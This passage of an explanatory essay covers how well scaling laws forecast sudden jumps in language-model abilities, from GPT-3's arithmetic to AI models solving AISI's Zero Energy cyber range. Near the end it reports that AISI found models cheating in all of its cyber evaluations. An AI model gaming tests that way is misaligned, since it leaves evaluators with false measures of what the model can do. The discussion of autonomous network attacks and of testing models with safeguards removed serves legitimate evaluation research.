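The paper's headline error of 0.05% is the best of these results, but the per-question forecast on Emoji Movie was 19% too high. These are still good forecasts, but they cover only a small increase in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and, because the amount of text grew in proportion, about 2.6 times the training compute. No score jumped, since the largest model still failed about 94% of the time on its better coding result and over 99% of the time on the other two tests. The researchers used the method to detect steady improvement in models that would normally score zero,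 but they did not track that improvement up to a sudden rise.

The estimate can also be too high. If the true success rate is 1% and sampling stops at the first success, the estimates average 4.7%. Stopping at the second success lowers the average to 1.9%. The method also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements.

The formula failed on eight tasks built around unusual patterns in the prompt. On five, improvement sped up as the models grew. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded, so the shape of the curve was unclear. Hu and colleagues could fit a more complicated curve to the five accelerating tasks afterwards, but did not predict them.

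They also proved that requiring several correct steps can't cause this acceleration if success at each step follows their formula. The easy steps improve quickly at first, then the hardest step limits overall accuracy, so the exponent falls as models grow. They suggest instead that a network has more than one way to solve the task, and that a method that improves faster with size becomes dominant in larger models. This would fit GPT-3's three-digit addition, where the exponent was much higher above 6.7 billion parameters. If they are right, a forecast based on the slower method would miss the rise, even with precise measurements of the small models.

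### Fine-tuning the small models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, 2024) tried to predict where scores would rise above chance. They used saved copies of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. With ordinary prompts, the 3-billion-parameter copies scored at or barely above chance on four tests, while the larger models eventually improved.

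The researchers fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter copies on different numbers of examples from each task. After fine-tuning, scores began to rise in weaker models, which had a higher training loss, and more examples moved the start of the rise further. They described the loss E at which the rise begins as

E = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. To predict what happens without fine-tuning, they set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

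The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four tests. The researchers then withheld the better 3-billion-parameter copies to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, the earliest successful forecast used models with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to improve on the test. The factor was 3.9 on the word problems of GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA, which tests grammatical judgement, and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. The often-quoted factor of four therefore holds on two of the four tests, and on one of those, GSM8K, a forecast from somewhat better models failed.

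An error of 0.1 in loss can mean a large error in model size. In a separate experiment on APPS, a difficult programming test, Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would start to rise at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this forecast against.

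The four successful forecasts were backtests, and Snell and colleagues compared versions of their formula on the same four tests. The method predicts where improvement starts but not how high the score will go. The researchers also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up the learning of a new ability or brings out one the model already has.

### From compute to score

Forecasting is easier once scores have started to rise. A common approach uses one formula to predict the loss on the correct answers from training compute and another to convert that loss into a score. Krajewski and colleagues compared this approach with their own formula, which predicts the score directly from compute. They fitted both to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and tested them on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

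The direct forecasts were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points across the benchmarks. The two-stage forecasts were off by 4.4 points when a straight line converted loss to score, and by 4.7 with an S-shaped curve. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors to compounding, since any error in the predicted loss carries over into the score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, the S-shaped two-stage method fitted the small models better than a direct formula with a break in it, but predicted the large models worse.

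Direct forecasts can reach further. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that forecasts of pass rates on one benchmark were useful when the small models were trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. But the methods in both studies need small models that already succeed often enough to measure, so neither gives much warning of a rise from zero.

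### Grading a model on someone else's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the tokens of a correct solution well. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* uses such predictions to assess weak models. The researchers fed a model written solutions and recorded how well it predicted each token, for example whether the right token was among its five most likely. They combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gave 80 proxies for ability.

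They then tried to predict the final scores of a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, from copies saved in the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million training steps. The full run used about 18 times as much compute as those early steps. For each of ten multiple-choice tests, they chose the proxy that extrapolated best within the early copies. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from ordinary loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. On an easy science test, however, the proxy forecast was off by 4.9 points, while the forecast from ordinary loss was off by only 0.1.

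All of this happened within one training run. Forecasting GPT-3's addition would have required curves that hold from small models to large ones, and the researchers did not test whether theirs do. They also did not forecast scores on hard reasoning tests, where early copies of a model are most likely to score near zero.

### Making the test easier

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, produced the most impressive forecast of a rise from near zero. They gave models varying amounts of help, measured how the score depended on both help and compute, and extrapolated to a large model with no help.

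One kind of hint shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. Neither helped very weak models much, which mostly failed even when shown the full solution. The researchers therefore also used a stronger "teacher" model that could see the solution. At each step, they multiplied the teacher's next-token scores by a hint level H and added them to the small model's own scores, so the small model gets no help from the teacher when H is zero.

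They fitted a single formula to all the results:

score = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the logarithm of training compute, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. F is a floor for models that nearly always fail, A and L set the top and bottom of the curve, and the three β constants set its position and steepness. The formula assumes that a given amount of help has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, whatever the model's size. Hints move small models onto the rising part of the curve, so their results show how steep it is.

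The main test used Delphi, a series of models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters. On GSM8K, every model trained with less than 10²² FLOPs solved at most 2% of the problems, while the largest, trained with 10²³ FLOPs, solved 25.9%. The hinted formula predicted the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. An ordinary curve fitted to the same smaller models' unaided scores predicted a score 13 points too low, and was still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs.

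The result depended on repeated training runs. The researchers trained most of the smaller models three times with different random starting points and averaged the scores. Across nine choices of which models to include, the average error was 3.3 points. With one run per size, it was 10.2 points, which would make a forecast of 25.9% nearly useless.

Text hints also helped with families of finished chat models. An ordinary curve fitted to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on the AIME mathematics competition predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. The forecast that used hints was off by 3.0 points. These too were backtests, and the method requires worked solutions, which may not exist for tasks that no person or model can yet do.

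### The wrong options matter too

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. The score depends on which option the model ranks highest, so forecasting it requires predicting the probabilities the model will assign to the wrong options as well as the correct one.

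Consider one question with four options, put to five models of increasing size.

| Model | Right option | Most likely wrong option | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 0 |
| 3 | 30% | 25% | 1 |
| 4 | 35% | 40% | 0 |
| 5 | 40% | 30% | 1 |

The probability of the right option rises by exactly five points each time, so a forecaster could confidently extend that line. But the answer is scored right, then wrong, then right again. At 40%, the model would also have been wrong if one alternative had received 45%.

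The researchers tested five model families on a dozen well-known benchmarks. For each question in ARC-Challenge, they calculated how strongly the models' results correlated with their training compute. When they used the log probability of the right answer, the correlation was above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. When they instead divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, the share fell to about 40%. Scoring answers as simply right or wrong weakened the correlations further. The Brier score did not help, because it also depends on the wrong options.

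Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a large test, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can change the score or leave it alone, depending on how close each one's probability was to the right option's. They suggest forecasting each option on each question separately, but haven't shown that this works.

GPT-3 got a sum right only if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than every wrong one. An accurate forecast of the correct answer's probability would therefore not have been enough to predict GPT-3's arithmetic score.

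### How often do the trends hold?

The successes above come from a few tests, often ones that the researchers chose. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) plotted scores against loss for 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, closely followed the simple curve that forecasters had been using. On the rest, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly.

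The trends also changed with the details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used a different number of answer options. Changing the text used to measure loss could even change which of two training datasets looked better.

Lourie and colleagues checked whether tasks fit one particular curve. They counted S-shaped improvement as a failure, although the formulas of Krajewski and of van Adrichem and their colleagues allow for it, so the 61% of tasks that failed may still be predictable. Fitting the curve after the fact also doesn't show that a task's results could have been forecast. The 39% is best read as a warning against assuming a simple trend without checking.

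Poor tuning may explain some of the disorder. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained tiny models with many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate. They found no usable scaling law for loss with 4 or 16 combinations at each size, but with 256 they found an accurate one in models of 4 to 34 million parameters. Small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones, so a badly tuned small model can make the trend look steeper or more erratic than it is. Even with careful tuning, small errors in the fit grow when researchers extrapolate, and the study predicted loss rather than success at tasks.

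Post-training adds another source of error. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for thousands of post-trained models and found that they varied widely even when the base models had used similar amounts of compute. They estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of compute, rather than the average score.

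On four of six benchmarks, this upper limit hardly changed from one period of a few months to the next. On difficult mathematics problems it kept rising, so a limit estimated from older models was too low for newer ones. Base models were already near the limit on a test of broad knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and on following instructions. A forecast from pretraining alone may therefore be accurate for knowledge but badly underestimate the mathematics performance that developers can later get from the same model. Zhang and colleagues compared periods only where the models' ranges of compute overlapped, so the stable limits are evidence about newer models but not larger ones.

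### Would anyone have seen GPT-3's addition coming?

Forecasts now work best on tasks where small models already succeed sometimes and a program can check the answer. OpenAI forecast coding results for a model trained with a thousand times more compute, at least for problems its small models could occasionally solve. For ordinary benchmarks where small models already score above chance, there is evidence of accurate forecasts from several times to about a hundred times ahead in compute. When small models score no better than chance, fine-tuning allows forecasts two to four times ahead, and hints have allowed forecasts a thousand times ahead on one set of word problems. None of these methods reliably predicts results on tasks where improvement accelerates or changes direction.

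GPT-3's largest model used 13.5 times as much compute as its 13-billion-parameter model, a gap well within the range of the better methods. The table applies the two simple fits from the start of this section to other tests. For four-digit addition, the first fit leaves out two models that scored zero.

| Few-shot test | Forecast from models up to 13 billion | Forecast from the last two of these | Actual |
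|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 61% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 10% | 82% | 80.4% |
| Four-digit addition | 1% | 5.5% | 25.5% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 13% | 12% | 29.2% |

The last two models give excellent forecasts for two- and three-digit addition because those scores had already begun to climb at 13 billion parameters. Both fits are far too low for the other two tests, where scores had not yet begun to climb. The success on three-digit addition also depends entirely on the 13-billion-parameter model, which OpenAI trained only once. When the same formula is fitted to only the six smaller models, it predicts that the largest will solve less than 3% of the sums.

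Sampling answers until one is correct would have helped little with three-digit addition, because the small models' scores were low but not zero. It might have helped more with four- and five-digit addition, where several models scored exactly zero. Krajewski and colleagues fit only scores at least five points above chance. That rule would have left only one model for three-digit addition, so no forecast would have been possible.

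Fine-tuning could plausibly have shown that a rise was near. GPT-2 Small solved 53% of two-digit additions after Muffo and colleagues trained it on ordinary written sums. The smallest GPT-3, which is about the same size, solved 2% from a prompt. So fine-tuning lets much weaker models do addition, as the method requires. But it would have predicted where the scores would start to rise, not that they would reach 80%.

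Hints seem the most promising method, because sums are easy to simplify. A researcher could reveal the first digit of the answer, then the first two, and measure how each model's accuracy changed. Nobody has published such a test on the GPT-3 family. With only one training run per model size, a forecast based on it might have been as unreliable as van Adrichem and colleagues' single-run results.

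## What do sudden jumps mean for foreseeing dangerous abilities?

The smaller GPT-3 models gave little sign that the largest would add well, and a harmful ability could appear in the same way. Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic drew on this worry in a policy argument that companies have strong reasons to release models whose abilities nobody fully knows. Because scaling laws make loss predictable, a developer can estimate what a lower loss will cost and compare that with what it expects to earn. This makes a large model a safer investment than most research, and scientific interest and prestige are further reasons to build one. But the developer can't predict which specific abilities the lower loss will bring, so it can't foresee all the harm the model might do.

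The argument depends on abilities being unpredictable, so it would still hold if every ability grew gradually, as long as nobody knew which ones were growing.

Ganguli and colleagues give three examples of abrupt gains. The first is GPT-3's three-digit addition, and the other two are weaker. DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% on the MMLU exams at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion, but those sizes differ almost fiftyfold. A family of Google models that write programs improved from 6% to 13% when their size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. All three abilities are fairly harmless, but the concern is that dangerous ones might also improve abruptly.

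One of their own experiments shows that an ability can go unnoticed even when it develops without a sudden jump. They asked models with up to 52 billion parameters to predict whether defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, a task they think language models should not be used for. Accuracy rose with size and reached 63% in the largest model, close to the 66% of COMPAS, an existing risk-scoring program. When the prompt mentioned race, the largest model's rate of false alarms was 2.2 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.9 times for COMPAS. None of this was visible in the loss curve, and it was found because someone thought to test for it.

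Their first policy proposal is to give academic and government researchers enough computing power to study large models. They point out that training GPT-3 cost an estimated several million dollars, while the Large Hadron Collider cost 5 billion. They accept that spreading compute more widely carries risks. A public facility could train models at sizes that companies skip, such as those between 13 and 175 billion parameters in the GPT-3 family. These models have little commercial value, but they would show whether an ability rises steadily or all at once.

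### Is a smooth curve reassuring?

If the measurement critique is right and all-or-nothing scoring produces the jumps, a finer score should rise steadily before a dangerous ability arrives. Researchers can use that rise as a warning only if they are already measuring the right thing and know what level is dangerous. The reoffending experiment didn't meet the first condition, because nobody had plotted the curve.

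The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose breaking into a network takes 32 steps, and a model has the same chance of getting each step right, independently of the others.

| Success per step | Whole attack, one attempt | At least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 4% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 83% |
| 95% | 19% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 72% | over 99.9% |

The success rate for a single attempt jumps when success per step rises from 90% to 99%. For an attacker who can make 50 attempts, the chance of succeeding at least once jumps earlier, between 80% and 90%, while the single-attempt rate is still close to zero. Someone who plotted only the success per step would see a steady rise throughout this range, with no sign that 85% was important.

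In real attacks, some steps are much harder than others, a model can often retry a failed step, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders. These details determine where the dangerous level lies, and people who understand attacks have to supply them because the curve doesn't include them.

### The argument over GPT-3

The same question came up soon after GPT-3, in a long-running dispute over how far trends can forecast AI. In 2021 the writer Gwern Branwen, who had argued early on that models would keep improving as they got larger, mocked loss-based forecasts with an imaginary conversation. Someone asks a forecaster at what loss a language model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, at what size models will start to learn from a few examples, and which ability will come next. The forecaster can't answer these questions and offers only to project how loss will keep falling.

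Gwern thought the overall curve was smooth because it averaged hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each with its own plateau and rise. Michaud and colleagues later proposed a similar account, the quantisation model.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expected progress to be mostly continuous. He was willing to predict benchmark scores, or how much people would pay for AI, from trends, and he asked critics who thought these were the wrong quantities to name another measurable one. Another gradualist had plotted GPT-3's result on a standard test of text prediction. It was one or two years ahead of the earlier trend, which he considered a break, though not a very shocking one.

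Gwern asked whether anyone had said in 2018 that GPT-2's behaviour would appear at about 1.5 billion parameters, and learning from examples at roughly ten times that size. Nobody in the exchange could point to such a forecast. Gwern had the better case on which abilities would appear and when. Christiano's approach works better once people have a test for an ability and the scores have begun to rise, as OpenAI's later forecast of GPT-4's coding results showed. For a dangerous ability, that may be too late to be of much use, or it may leave a year to prepare, depending on how fast the scores rise after they leave zero.

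The blogger nostalgebraist was less impressed with GPT-3's arithmetic, calling it late and noisy. The scores partly support this, since only the largest model could do the longer sums and extra examples sometimes made a model worse. But noise can't explain a jump as large as the one in three-digit addition. If that description is right, such a signal would be hard to act on as a warning of dangerous abilities.

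### Zero Energy

Gwern's question about hacking is now closer to being answered. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measures their hacking skill on cyber ranges. These are simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help, by chaining many steps and recovering when one fails. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no weak route planted by its designers for models to find.

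AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the cyber range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The range had taken five months to design, build and secure. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

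The test was easier than a real attack. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, the models ran without their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. If all three models had the same advantages, though, those advantages can't explain why only two succeeded.

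With so few runs, a score that goes from none to all may overstate the change in the true success rate. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true rate as low as 78%. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had twelve attempts, its failures are compatible with a rate as high as 22%. In the 32-step example, success per step would have to rise only from 95.4% to 99.2% to raise the overall rate from 22% to 78%. Thesis9 adds that, according to AISI, the older model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

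In other tests, GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol already had some success. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the two models on hacking challenges that use real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges, the hardest group. On separate tests that require a full attack from start to finish, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. So GPT-5.6 Sol could already carry out some complete attacks, even though it failed on Zero Energy.

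### How far did the weaker models get?

Counting only finished attacks hides how far a model got before it failed. On an earlier range called The Last Ones, AISI also counted the steps each model completed. The range simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

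The step count did give a warning, since a model that gets halfway through an attack clearly has some ability. But it would have been hard to base a forecast on it. If all the steps were equally difficult and a run ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22% of the time. It would then have only about a 9% chance of failing ten times in a row, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. Probably a few of the steps were much harder than the rest. In that case, the average is a poor guide to how close a model is to finishing, because a model may complete the easy steps and then make no progress.

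By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in a comparison that The Decoder describes, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. So evaluators knew it was strong at hacking by the standards of the time, but they didn't know how much stronger a model had to be to solve Zero Energy. AISI still can't say how much harder the new range is. Without a common scale for the two ranges, evaluators can't use steady progress on one to predict when a model will solve the other.

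No model that AISI tested on Zero Energy lies between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Mascellino (2026) reported on Sol's preview on 29 June in *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*, and Forlini (2026) reported on Astra's release on 3 September in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. The gap of about ten weeks is less than half the time it took to build the range.

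The two models may differ in more than age, because Sol is also OpenAI's cheaper line. GPT-6.2 has a Sol version too, and running it on Zero Energy would help show how much of the contrast comes from the newer generation and how much from the more expensive line.

Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model can meet that threshold by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Zero Energy tests roughly this ability, and its results support the rating. But OpenAI based the warning on preliminary tests of Astra itself, so it could help decide how to release the model but came too late to help decide whether to train it.

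### Jumps by size, by release and by month

GPT-3's jump came within a single model family, while the jump on Zero Energy came between successive products. From one product to the next, developers change the data, the training methods and how much a model reasons before acting, and any of these changes could have caused the jump. A jump between releases therefore isn't evidence of a threshold in model size. Pachocki associated new cybersecurity abilities with a loss below 0.8, but he did so after the fact, so this doesn't establish a threshold either.

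Plotting scores against time doesn't require knowing how a model was trained, and policymakers often want to know how abilities change over time. The research group Epoch AI (2026) took this approach in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, and found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear, so even "hacking" is too broad to treat as one ability.

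Seven months ahead of the trend is a real jump, but a modest one compared with GPT-3's jump in addition. A model had a skill in April that would have been expected around November on the trend. Defenders lost seven months of preparation, which may matter a great deal to them, even though the jump would look small on a graph covering several years.

A forecast based on a time trend also depends on estimating the rate correctly. AISI estimates the length of the longest tasks that models can do reliably, measured by the time human experts need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute put the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. The first figure implies growth of 2.8 times in a year and the second 5.9 times. Newer models then beat the earlier projections too. Each new model may look like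 a jump because the forecast assumed too slow a rate.

Broad measures are steadier. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra held the record at 169 until 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. At the earlier rate, the record should have risen by about 2.6 points between the two releases, but it rose by 5. If GPT-6 Astra was exactly on trend, Claude Fable 5.2 was about two months ahead of the trend.

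The index moved by a few points while a test of one dangerous ability went from never solved to always solved. Ganguli and colleagues described the same pattern in 2022, using the loss rather than an average of benchmarks. The index helps us judge whether AI as a whole is speeding up, but even a forecaster who had predicted it perfectly would not have known when models would solve Zero Energy.

Infrequent releases can also make steady progress look abrupt. If a company's models improve by 14 points a year and it releases one every six months, outsiders see nothing for half a year and then a jump of 7 points. They can't tell whether the jump came from a sudden gain in training or a long wait between releases, but the company can, because it has the versions in between.

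### What an evaluator can do

Those intermediate versions are probably the most useful thing evaluators could ask for. Developers save copies of a model during training, and testing several of them would show whether an ability came gradually. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives a small example from the spring of 2026. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, where the earlier one had managed 3. Two versions and ten runs are not enough to show a gradual improvement, because the difference could easily be chance. The newer version also solved an industrial range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

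More runs would help especially when the measured success rate is low. Ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of 26%, which is high for an attacker with several targets. To show that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 failures in a row. The median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy was $168, and 300 runs at that price would cost about $50,000. That is a lot for one test but very little compared with the cost of training such a model.

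AISI found that raising the limit on the compute an agent may use in each run changes both its measured ability and how fast the best models seem to be improving. A model that fails at a low limit may succeed at a higher one, so testing at a single limit can create an apparent jump, just as a strict scoring rule can. Plotting the success rate against the number of tokens used shows whether it has levelled off or is still rising at the limit.

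Step counts are useful despite their faults, and evaluators can improve them by giving more weight to the steps that stop most models. That is harder on a range like Zero Energy, where nobody planted a route and two models may get in by different routes. Evaluators could instead score milestones that any route has to pass, such as obtaining a first password or reaching a protected part of the network. They also need to read what the model did, since AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that cheats its way past a step hasn't shown the skill the step was meant to test.

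A test that counts only successes stops measuring improvement once models always succeed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have perfect scores on Zero Energy, but Constantin reports that the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4 and the median cost from $429 to $168. AISI plans to give the next version of the range two starting points, one outside the network and one inside it. The scores would then show when a model can move around a network but can't yet break into it.
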